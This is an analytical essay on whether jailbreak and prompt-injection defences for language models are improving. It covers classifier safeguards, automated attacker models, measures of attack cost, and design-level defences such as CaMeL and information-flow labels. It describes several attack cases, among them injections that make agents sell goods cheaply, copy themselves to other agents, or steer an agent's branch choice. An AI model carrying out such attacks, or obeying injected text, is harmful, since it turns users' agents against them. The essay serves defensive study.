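Using a larger model to check the answers made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run, so Cunningham and colleagues split the checking into two stages. A cheap first check reads every conversation and passes suspicious ones, about 10% of the total, to a better and more expensive classifier. The first check can be overcautious because it does not refuse anything itself. In the final version, the first check is a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity. The model already produces that activity as it writes, so the probe adds almost nothing to the running cost.

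The final system needs less than a fortieth as much computation as the classifier that reads everything. Going by the 2025 figures, that is about 1% of the computation needed to run the model. The system flags 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version. For a service with ten million conversations a day, this means interrupting 5,000 instead of 38,000.

There is less evidence about attackers. In 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions. But people found one in 3,700 hours of the public demonstration, and at that rate testers would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. Testers also found serious vulnerabilities less often than with any earlier version, and took longer to find the first, which is more informative. The results still call for caution, because participants in an intermediate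 version's bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak, while experts outside the programme found some with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Such tools are improving too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It searches against a live target, a kind of attack that FAR.AI's test left out.

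### Attack software that the defender owns

Developers also build their own attack software to find weaknesses before others do. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained solely to attack other models, using as much computation as some of its largest training runs of this type.

GPT-Red learned by attacking a group of defending models in simulated workplaces. In each workplace, it controlled something an outsider might control, such as the body of an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file. It earned a reward when its hidden instructions worked, and the defenders earned one when they ignored the instructions and finished their job. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red, which it keeps private, to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

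In a copy of an earlier competition, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human attackers had succeeded in 13%. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that was running a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the agent to sell expensive items for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

GPT-5.6 Sol resists these attacks well. One type that GPT-Red's predecessor discovered succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which sit in the prompt itself, succeed against it in 0.05% of attempts. OpenAI also reports that the model's other abilities did not suffer and that it is no more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

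The 0.05% figure is the success rate per attempt. If every attempt had the same chance, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, though in practice some scenarios are probably much more vulnerable than others. GPT-Red does adapt to its target's responses between attempts. But GPT-5.6 Sol learned from GPT-Red's attacks, and OpenAI does not report retraining GPT-Red against the finished model. Researchers beat the hardened Go programs by retraining their attacker in this way.

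OpenAI reported in October 2026 that the newer GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections. It withstood 97.13% of indirect injections, which arrive in documents or web pages that an agent fetches, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). Cross took the second figure from a research blog's analysis of OpenAI's documentation. Cross doesn't give the number of attempts or say whether the attacks adapted to the model, so both scores are hard to compare with the results for GPT-5.6.

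Indirect injections are the more worrying kind because they let a stranger attack someone else's agent. A score of 97.13% means the model fails in about one attempt in 35. If that rate applied to every attempt, someone who planted 24 injections would have an even chance of at least one working. OpenAI describes some of its older tests of indirect injection as "saturated" now that its models score above 97%. That would be a sensible description of a test for ordinary mistakes, but an attacker is interested in the remaining 3%.

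One successful injection may also lead to more. Cross reports that OpenAI's red team found injections in simulations that made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and copy the injection into its emails, files and chat messages, where other agents would read it. In its account of using a similar trained attacker against a browser agent, OpenAI called prompt injection an open challenge that it expected to work on "for years to come".

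### A newer model that was easier to persuade

Developers choose which of their own test results to publish, so outside tests across several releases are valuable. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three successive Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two kinds of attack on each model. In the tree search, another AI model adapts a request to the target's replies for up to three rounds. In the persuasion attack, the attacking model rewrites the request once, for example as a question from a researcher, without seeing a reply.

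Five AI models from different companies judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of them found the answer harmful. The attack success rate here is the share of attacks that succeeded, counting each tree search as one attack.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
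| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attacks that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, answered attacks only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attacks only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled in Fable 5.1, a minor update. Someone who tested only well-known static disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved, because these succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Franco did not try them on Fable 5.1.

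Franco warns against reading the top row as a simple ranking of robustness. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44% of the attacks, and an empty answer cannot be harmful. Among attacks that drew an answer, tree search succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 about equally often, so most of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from declining to respond. Declining to respond does not explain the persuasion results, where Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5 even among attacks that drew an answer.

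A refusal does stop an attack, so Fable 5's refusals count in its favor when judging defense alone. The correction matters because a model that refuses often will probably turn away some honest customers too, which gives the company a good commercial reason to make the next version refuse less. This may have happened with Fable 5.1, though Franco's data cannot confirm it. The corrected figures are also imperfect, because the three models did not answer the same requests.

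The tripling may also be overstated because Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two, and a stronger attacker would have raised the success rate against Fable 5.1. He therefore defends the direction of the change but not its size. A better attacker is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since it should have succeeded more often on every kind of request. Tree searches on child-safety requests succeeded about half as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges have to agree, but Fable 5 came out best whatever number was required.

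Attempts to get help with hacking succeeded about 1% of the time or less against both Fable models, compared with 9% against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's worst result was on requests for help with psychological manipulation, 46% of which succeeded. So the update kept the gains on hacking, where Anthropic had a lot to lose, but weakened resistance in other areas.

Ordinary faults can also return in a new version, as the problem of missing facts did with GPT-6.2 Sol, but customers will notice and complain. Hardly any honest user will notice that a model has become easier to talk into explaining fraud, so the developer has to check by rerunning the attacks on every release.

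### Why the cost of an attack is the better measure

Franco's percentages don't measure how hard the attacker had to work. Successful attacks in his tests usually took little effort, and about half the successful tree searches on the Fable models succeeded in the first of the three rounds. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why effort matters. Suppose one model writes a defamatory article as soon as someone asks, and another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

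Cryptographers have long rated systems by their *work factor*, the amount of computation needed to break them. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply the idea to language models. They let an attack run for n attempts and record two quantities:

- S(n), the share of harmful requests that succeed within n attempts
- C(n), the average computation spent per request by then, including the target's answers and any work done by an attacking model

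Plotting S against C as n grows gives a curve of risk against effort. This is close to the curve that security researchers wanted in 1993, turned upside down and with computation in place of effort. To summarise it in one number, they take the computation at which half the requests have succeeded:

C₅₀ = the smallest C(n) for which S(n) ≥ 0.5

If the attack never reaches a 50% success rate within the allowed attempts, C₅₀ is infinite. This only reflects the test's limit on attempts, since a longer attack might reach 50%.

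The measure reveals large differences between attacks. Within ten attempts, fixed jailbreak templates succeeded on 94% of requests to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and an attack that uses the model's internal calculations succeeded on 73%. Those rates are fairly similar, but reaching the halfway point took 23 trillion operations with the templates and 400 trillion with the other attack. An attacker would choose the templates, so a defence that stopped only the attack that needs more computation would achieve very little.

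Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how resistance changes during training, using Tulu 3, an open model with a separate version available for each stage. With the template attack, C₅₀ was 9 trillion operations before any safety training and rose to 52 trillion after the model had learned to imitate good answers, including refusals. It then fell to 41 trillion after training on human preferences and to 26 trillion, half its peak, after training on tasks with checkable answers. These two later stages were meant to make the model more useful. Resistance could plausibly fall in the same way between two commercial releases.

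An average across topics hides weak spots here as well. On a Qwen model with extra safety training, an attacker needed about five times as much computation for requests about harassment as for requests about cybercrime. For cybercrime, the extra training had reduced the average computation needed for a successful attack.

Computation has drawbacks as a measure of effort. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen model took 20 times as much computation to break with the more computation-heavy attack as a version one-fifteenth its size. Most of that increase arose because a larger model needs more computation for every attempt, so it doesn't show that the larger model resisted 20 times as well. Outsiders also don't know how much computation a commercial chatbot uses, and they pay the listed price whatever the amount. *Fair ASR* (2026) instead allows each attack the same number of queries to the target,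 which is easier to check but counts queries equally however much computation they use. The experiments in *Risk Under Pressure* used small open models, at most ten attempts and no attacks tailored to a defence, so the method is more useful than the particular numbers.

Dollars are probably the most useful unit for a company deciding how much protection is enough, because it can compare them with what an attack is worth. But the calculation should include how many requests a jailbreak works for, as well as the price of finding it. A universal jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find costs $14 per request if it works for 1,000 requests, and $1,400 per request if the company notices and fixes it after ten. Fast fixes therefore raise the attacker's cost per request even if the next jailbreak is just as easy to find. Severity also matters, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting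 it separately from cost and compliance, because a single combined score would not show which of them had changed.

### Hours of work that software can do

The best-defended models have become much harder to break, at least for the harms their developers care about most. The institute's hours, the rarer vulnerabilities in Anthropic's classifiers, and FAR.AI's dollar estimates all support the temporary-gap view's claim that engineering effort works. None of this evidence shows that the gap is closing. Skilled attackers with enough time have kept succeeding, and the most impressive results are either low attack success rates per attempt or searches that ended when the testers' budget ran out.

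The rising time and expense of attacks would be enough protection if they stayed beyond attackers' means. However, much of the evidence measures hours of expert work, and AI is making that work less expensive. GPT-Red found attacks in far more scenarios than people did. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to turn 30 published jailbreak papers into working attack software in an average of 28 minutes per paper, with no human help. The reproduced attacks succeeded about as often as the originals. A program may soon be able to do seven hours of expert jailbreaking work overnight for a few dollars.

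Defenders can use the same software, and they have some advantages. OpenAI can practise attacks on a model before anyone else has access to it, and it does not share its best attacker. Whether automation favours attackers or defenders probably depends on how well a defence trained against one attacker works against a different one.

Attackers can also avoid the best-defended models. FAR.AI found that the cost of breaking the leading models it tested varied by a factor of more than 100. Anyone who downloads an open model can cheaply strip out its refusals, and its developer cannot patch the copy. The institute estimated in its trends report that open models were four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones, so attackers who don't need the latest capabilities have little reason to break a proprietary model.

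For this reason, the institute presents safeguards as a way to delay misuse rather than prevent all of it. It argues that strong protection on the most capable models creates an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what a new capability can do and most malicious users cannot yet easily access it. Software companies could use those months to repair vulnerabilities that the new model can find, and health authorities could prepare for new biological threats. A safeguard that skilled attackers can eventually break may still be very useful if it holds for that long.

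## Can better design remove whole classes of attack?

Defenders can make each attack harder, or they can change a system's design so that a whole class of attack stops working. Computer security engineers have done the latter several times, and those cases are the best precedent for the view that jailbreaks and prompt injection are temporary.

Anderson, whose part-time attacker needed to find only one of a million bugs, described two ways for the defender to overcome that disadvantage. One is to find a single fix that might remove many bugs. If half of the dangerous ones are stack overflows, a type of memory error, a new compiler (the software that turns code into a runnable program) might eliminate all of those. The other is to make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find every bug in it.

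A single fix has to remove nearly all the bugs to make much difference. If it removed half of the million bugs, Anderson's attacker would need two years instead of one to find a bug, and if it removed 99.9%, he would need a thousand years. Anderson doubted that the small security-critical part would arrive soon, because it would make applications harder to write, and companies like Microsoft needed other firms to write them for their platforms.

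### Databases that cannot mistake a name for a command

A website that looks up customers in a database sends the database a command, usually in a language called SQL. A careless programmer builds the command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types Smith, the command amounts to 'find the customer whose name is "Smith"'. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the quotation mark ends the name early and the database runs the rest as a command. Programmers can filter out suspicious input, but attackers then look for spellings the filter misses.

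A *parameterised query* prevents SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The command has a blank where the name belongs, and the database fixes the command's structure before filling in the blank. If the visitor types SQL, the database just searches for a customer with that text as their name. As David C points out, the database can then never interpret the input as an instruction.

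Parameterised queries, the fix for SQL injection, took more than a decade to spread. The attack became public knowledge in the 1990s, and Java's standard database tools already included parameterised queries in 1997. Yet David C dates the peak of the attacks to around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few were protected. He says a decade of break-ins and data leaks led to better defaults. Programmers whose tools use parameterised queries by default can avoid SQL injection even if they have never heard of it.

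### Memory errors in Android

A program written in C or C++ might set aside room in memory for 64 characters and then copy in 80. The extra 16 overwrite whatever comes next, which may include the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can take over the program. A *memory-safe language* prevents this by keeping the program within the space it set aside. It also stops the program from using memory it has already released.

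The Morris worm spread across the early internet in 1988 partly through an error of this kind. Memory-safe languages already existed, but they usually ran more slowly and gave programmers less control over the hardware, so operating system developers stayed with C and C++. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, does most of its checking before the program runs and is about as fast as C. Google began supporting Rust in Android in 2021.

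Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, according to the security firm ThreatDown, and to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years, and in 2025 it dropped below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in Rust, without waiting to replace all the old code.

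Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in five million lines, which Google caught before release, and people have had less time to look for flaws in newer code. But even if another 99 remain undiscovered in the Rust code, it would have a fiftieth as many per line as the C and C++ code.

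Google adopted Rust for security and found that it also saved time. Changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and engineers rolled back medium and large ones about a quarter as often. Most security work slows developers down, so this improvement was unusually easy to argue for. Rust does not protect Android from attackers who exploit flaws unrelated to memory safety, which made up more than 80% of the vulnerabilities in 2025.

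### Keys that nobody can afford to guess

Encryption gives the defender a much larger advantage than any defence for language models has so far. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but adds very little work for the owner. DES, an American standard from 1977, used 56-bit keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a DES key in 56 hours. The replacement standard, AES, uses keys of at least 128 bits. A machine a billion times faster than the 1998 one would need about 60 billion years, on average, to find a 128-bit key.

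On Littlewood and colleagues' curve of survival against effort, this keeps the chance of survival close to 1 for any amount of guessing an attacker could manage, as long as nobody finds a mathematical shortcut. Making a chatbot fail half as often, by contrast, only doubles the attacker's effort.

Good encryption also spread slowly. Netscape's browser could encrypt web traffic in 1995, but for years most sites encrypted only passwords and payments, if anything. In 2010 a free program called Firesheep let anyone on a café's Wi-Fi take over the accounts of other people using it. Sites had to buy certificates and install them by hand until Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began issuing free ones automatically in 2015. Chrome started marking all unencrypted pages "Not secure" in 2018. By then most browsing was encrypted, more than twenty years after encryption became available.

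Attackers now mostly bypass the encryption by stealing keys or tricking people into typing passwords into a fake site. The thieves in Anderson and Needham's bank case likewise never had to break the PIN encryption.

### Why a language model is not like a database

Parameterised queries, memory safety and encryption all enforce rules that a machine can check without interpreting meaning. A database can treat a submitted name as data without determining whether it is malicious. Language models do not separate instructions from data, so David C argued in December 2025 that it may never be possible to stop prompt injection the way parameterised queries stopped SQL injection. Detectors, extra training and markers around untrusted text are only attempts to add that separation afterwards.

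David C prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the usual name for a program that someone tricks into using permissions they don't have themselves. Programmers can normally repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so he advises developers to limit what the system can do. He likes the rule that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what its owner would let the stranger do.

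The rule is safe, but it excludes much of what people want an assistant to do. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports on a paper whose designs make the same trade-off, gaining security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

Simple restrictions can also backfire. Ariel Fogel of OWASP described attacks in which a list of permitted commands helped the attacker, because the company had already approved every command the attack needed (Poireault). Such a list allows an agent to run an approved command regardless of who asked for it.

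David C's argument applies to the model itself, so the software around the model might provide the missing boundary. He cites *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich describe an attempt to build one.

### CaMeL, which plans before it reads

The system, CaMeL, builds on an idea from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. One model has access to tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles this in five steps:

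1. A *planner* model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the notes and stores the text in a variable that the planner cannot read.
3. A *quarantined* model reads the notes and returns the name and the address in a fixed format. It cannot call any tools.
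4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people allowed to read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags.
5. Before the document goes out, a security policy checks the tags. If the address came from an untrusted source, the interpreter can block the message or ask the user to approve it.

The first three steps protect the *control flow*, meaning which actions the agent takes and in what order. An instruction in the notes to delete every file has no effect, because the program contains no step that deletes files and the model reading the notes cannot add one. Much like a parameterised query, CaMeL fixes the structure of the task before any untrusted text arrives.

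Fixing the plan's structure in advance is not enough, because the notes might cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan would then run as written but send the document to the wrong person. The tags and policies in the last two steps are meant to prevent this, and they are CaMeL's main addition to Willison's idea. Willison accepts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that his own design had this flaw, and he calls CaMeL the first defence he has seen presented as offering strong guarantees.

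The control-flow guarantee holds even if the quarantined model follows every injected instruction it reads, so an attacker who adapts to the model's weaknesses still cannot add an action to the plan. CaMeL also follows Anderson's second suggestion fairly closely, because its security depends mainly on an interpreter and policies that people can inspect, and much less on the behaviour of a very large model.

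#### The cost in completed tasks

An agent that plans before reading anything cannot change its plan when it finds something unexpected. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on 112 industrial-maintenance tasks assigned to several cooperating agents. When each agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, it fell by 13.4 points. Most of the failures occurred because the need for another step became clear only after the agent had seen some data.

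CaMeL's drawbacks are far greater with smaller models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer. The models completed 59.4% of ordinary tasks without a defence and 24.9% with CaMeL, which also used more than three times as much text per task. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of cases. However, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against one model. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while a less restrictive design completed 59.

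The policies can also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching them on halved the number CaMeL completed on a set of banking tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues left the policies off, so their figures understate the loss under full protection. The smaller loss for the strongest models is still encouraging, because it suggests that better planning will let systems with this kind of security complete more tasks.

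#### What an attacker can still do

A plan can contain branches, such as "if there is a cookie banner, close it". The attacker cannot add a branch but may be able to influence which one the agent takes. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In an attack they called "branch steering", they disguised an advertisement as a cookie banner, so that the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site.

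A policy can allow or block an instruction to send money based on the account named, but it can't do the same for a click at a point on the screen without information about what is displayed there. Agents that operate a computer by clicking also need much longer plans, averaging 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for office tasks. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

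CaMeL also does not ensure that the agent's reports are true. Someone who controls a web page can still get a false sentence into a summary of it.

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and the system has to ask for approval when the policies do not settle a case. People who receive too many requests start approving everything. Willison mentions that Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

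The interpreter also has flaws. Garby and colleagues noticed that it marks a variable as secret only when a secret causes the program to change it. Suppose a program changes a variable only if a customer's balance is low. If the variable stays the same, the balance must be high, but the interpreter still treats the variable as public and lets the program reveal it. But these are ordinary software errors, and programmers can fix them without making a language model harder to fool.

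### The designs that followed

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, which is a problem when agents give each other instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, all running CaMeL, to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to someone called Julie. They hid an instruction in the database to email the summary to an outsider as well. The first two agents correctly treated the text as untrusted data. But the second included the text in its request to the third, which treated the request as coming from its user and planned the extra email.

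Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instructions. On a test with 949 attacks per model, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with separate channels. On the maintenance tasks, separating the channels lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

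Xu and colleagues removed another weak point by giving the model no control over the security rules. In CapLite, the agent has to commit to every action that changes something before it reads any untrusted data. Ordinary code then allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and anything else that determines whom or what the action affects. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and neither did smaller sets of attacks that the researchers had designed against CapLite itself. CapLite completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than CaMeL, while using less than a fifth as much text. But it is inflexible. If a user asks it to pay a bill and the amount appears only on the bill, it has to stop and ask.

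Garby and colleagues built an interpreter whose tracking of secret and untrusted data comes with computer-checked proofs. On the banking tasks, with enforcement always on, their agent did about as well as CaMeL without its policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) check the whole plan before it runs. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, their software can reject a plan that leaves out the approval and tell the planner what is missing. CaMeL would detect the problem only when it reached that step.

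### From research to products

Companies have begun to use these ideas, mostly as optional features or in weaker forms. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related system from Microsoft researchers. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before each use of a tool. In May 2026, Microsoft added it to its toolkit for building agents.

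Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads bug reports from the public. A report might trick the agent into opening a file of passwords, but the file's private label prevents the agent from posting the contents in a public comment. FIDES is experimental, and developers have to switch it on. If they forget to label a data source, FIDES treats the data as trusted, which is the opposite of the safe default that helped end SQL injection. An experimental version for GitHub's coding agent covers only selected tools, according to Microsoft's *Information-flow control*.

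The labels can also prevent accidents. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him confidential sales figures, and Marco, who is not allowed to see them, has written to ask about sales. Once the agent has read both messages, only people entitled to read both may see its reply:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

The agent therefore cannot send the reply to Marco without asking Alex first. Nobody attacked the system, so the labels have prevented a reliability problem. That gives customers an everyday reason to want them. If the labels also reduce requests for approval, they might spread as Rust did, by making work easier.

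Chrome uses less of CaMeL's design. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google explains that the model planning the browser agent's actions still reads untrusted web pages, so it is vulnerable to injection. A second model, partly inspired by CaMeL, vetoes actions that do not serve the user's goal. It sees only a description of each proposed action, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. Google Cloud lists this second model among the protections for Chrome's automatic browsing feature.

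Some of Chrome's other checks are fixed rules, such as asking the user before the agent visits a banking site. But the second model still has to judge whether an action fits the user's goal, and it can be wrong. Google accepted this weaker guarantee so that the agent could react to what it finds on a page.

### Why jailbreaks are harder to design away

CaMeL can limit prompt injection by tracking where each piece of text came from, so it does not have to detect whether the text is malicious. This does not stop jailbreaks, because the forbidden request comes from the user, whose instructions CaMeL treats as fully trusted. If a user asked for help sending threatening letters and the planner produced a plan, CaMeL would carry it out and protect it from outside interference.

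Blocking such a request requires judging whether the requested content is harmful, and nobody has a formal specification of "harmful". The rule that a program must not write outside its own memory is the same for every program, but whether an explanation of nerve agents is harmful depends on how detailed it is, what the reader already knows and what they intend to do. A toxicology student and a poisoner could type the same question. A user can also split a dangerous project into individually harmless questions, and a rule strict enough to block all of them would block much of ordinary chemistry.

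Written rules like those behind Anthropic's classifiers do not solve this, because a model still has to interpret them and an attacker can search for cases that it misjudges. A chatbot also has no small security-critical part to check, because its refusals come from the same billions of numbers that produce the rest of its answers. Proving that no input leads to a harmful answer would first require a definition of harm.

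Developers can sometimes replace a judgment about harm with a check that ordinary software can perform. A parcel firm's chatbot that can only choose from replies its staff have written will never swear at a customer. A company can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data, though a capable model may work some of it out and users can supply the rest. It can also offer detailed help with virology only to laboratories whose identity it has checked. The software then has to establish who is asking, and the company still has to guard against stolen passwords and dishonest employees, but companies have decades of experience managing those problems.

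## When does the worst case determine the harm that occurs?

A weakness does no damage until someone exploits it, and most people who could attack an AI system never try. Evidence that skilled attackers can succeed is therefore not enough to establish the fourth premise, that the worst case sets the harm. The harm that attacks cause in a year is the product of three factors:

harm = N × p × L

N is the number of attacks people attempt, p is the share that succeed, and L is the average loss from a success. Red teams mostly measure p or the effort needed for a breach, and their results give little information about N or L.

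The factors also affect one another. Attackers who want money attempt more attacks when each attack is more likely to succeed or earns more, so a change in p can also change N.

### Forty-dollar thefts and a trillion-dollar attack

Suppose criminals plant instructions on web pages telling AI shopping agents to buy them a $40 gift card. (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.) Agents read a million of these instructions a year and obey 0.2% of them, so customers lose

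1,000,000 × 0.002 × $40 = $80,000

Some agents will be much easier to fool than others, but if 100 of the million attempts reach an agent that obeys every time, those 100 attempts account for only $4,000 of the loss. The average success rate determines nearly all the harm, and halving it will at least halve the harm.

The developer may do even better. If each attempt costs the criminals 5 cents and earns them 8 cents on average, they make a profit. Halving the success rate reduces their earnings to 4 cents per attempt, so they lose money and will probably stop. If they stop, the harm falls to zero, even though the agents still obey one instruction in a thousand.

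Now suppose that 20 groups a year seek a chatbot's help with a biological weapon. Each has a 1% chance of getting useful help, and a group that gets it has a 10% chance of carrying out an attack that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is

20 × 0.01 × 0.1 × $1 trillion = $20 billion a year

In most years the actual loss is zero. The chance of ten years without an attack is 82%, so a company that judged its safeguards by their record would probably be satisfied with them.

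The average success rate is also misleading here. The expected loss would be the same if 19 of the groups had no chance of success and the most skilled one had a 20% chance, but a safeguard that stopped only the 19 would not reduce that loss. If each group can ask the chatbot 100 times instead of once, with an independent 1% chance each time, the chance of at least one attack in a given year rises from 2% to 73%.

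### Why most weak passwords go unpunished

The main objection to the fourth premise predates chatbots. Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* why most internet users escape harm despite ignoring most security advice. In one survey they cite, 20% of people had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password, yet estimates put the annual share of users whose accounts were hijacked below 5%. If attackers always exploited the weakest link, far more people should have been victims.

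Their answer is that most attackers go after crowds, because attacking a million people costs little more than attacking a thousand. The profit from attacking N users is

U = (1 − s) · (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

where s is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, pᵢ is the chance that user i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is what the attacker gains from that user, and C(N) is the total cost. Some users may be easy money, but the attacker does not know which ones and has to pay for all the failures too.

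Suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password. Software can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for another 1%. If these are independent, an attacker who tries a million people gets into one account on average. Anyone else who tries the same trick gets into the same account, so if it contains $100 and 100 attackers compete for it, each can expect about $1. The attack is profitable only if searching for a million people's details costs less than that.

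If enough people choose better passwords, the attack therefore loses money and nobody uses it, which also protects people with weak passwords. An attack can also go unused because another is easier. Florêncio and Herley mention a clever way to bypass the PIN on European bank cards, which thieves hardly needed while American cards worked without a PIN.

Software vulnerabilities follow a similar pattern. Allodi, a security researcher at Eindhoven, cites evidence that attackers on the web used only about 100 of 50,000 publicly reported vulnerabilities, or 0.2%. Allodi and Massacci (2015) explain this by modeling attackers as "work-averse", meaning that they have limited resources for building new attacks and keep using an old one while it still works. In this model, software updates prompt attackers to build a new attack, but the discovery of another vulnerability usually does not.

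These are good reasons not to assume that every successful jailbreak will lead to harm. But Florêncio and Herley limit their model to strangers who want money. They exclude people motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, as well as advanced persistent threats, which are well-resourced groups that pursue one target for a long time. A group trying to make a biological weapon does not need to profit from it.

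Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, also points out that the profit condition protects no one if the gain is unlimited or an attack costs nothing, because every weakness is then worth exploiting. He thinks neither is true of ordinary cybercrime. Even when a script finds victims almost for free, it is difficult to identify the ones worth the trouble and to turn access into money.

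Herley uses an example to show why victims are hard to find. Suppose one person in 100 is worth attacking, and a clue picks out a group in which 90% are. If only one person in 100,000 is worth attacking, the same clue picks out a group in which about 0.9% are. (Herley gives 0.09%, using an approximation that is inaccurate for probabilities as high as 90%.) An attacker who needs one success in 20 attempts to break even could make money in the first population but not in the second.

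### Knocking over the stop sign

Researchers can also overestimate a threat by studying attacks that nobody has a reason to use. Papers on fooling image recognition often described an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a driverless car misreads it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that this attacker could knock the sign over instead. That takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and hides the sign from the car every time.

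"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed much the same attacker, who receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. It found no convincing example of a real product that someone would want to attack under that restriction. A defence could therefore score well against the worst case in such a paper without making anyone safer.

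The same test is useful for jailbreaks. Someone who wants a fraudulent email could spend hours getting a well-defended chatbot to write it, but they could also write it themselves or use an open model. The harm a jailbreak adds depends on how much harder the alternatives would have been.

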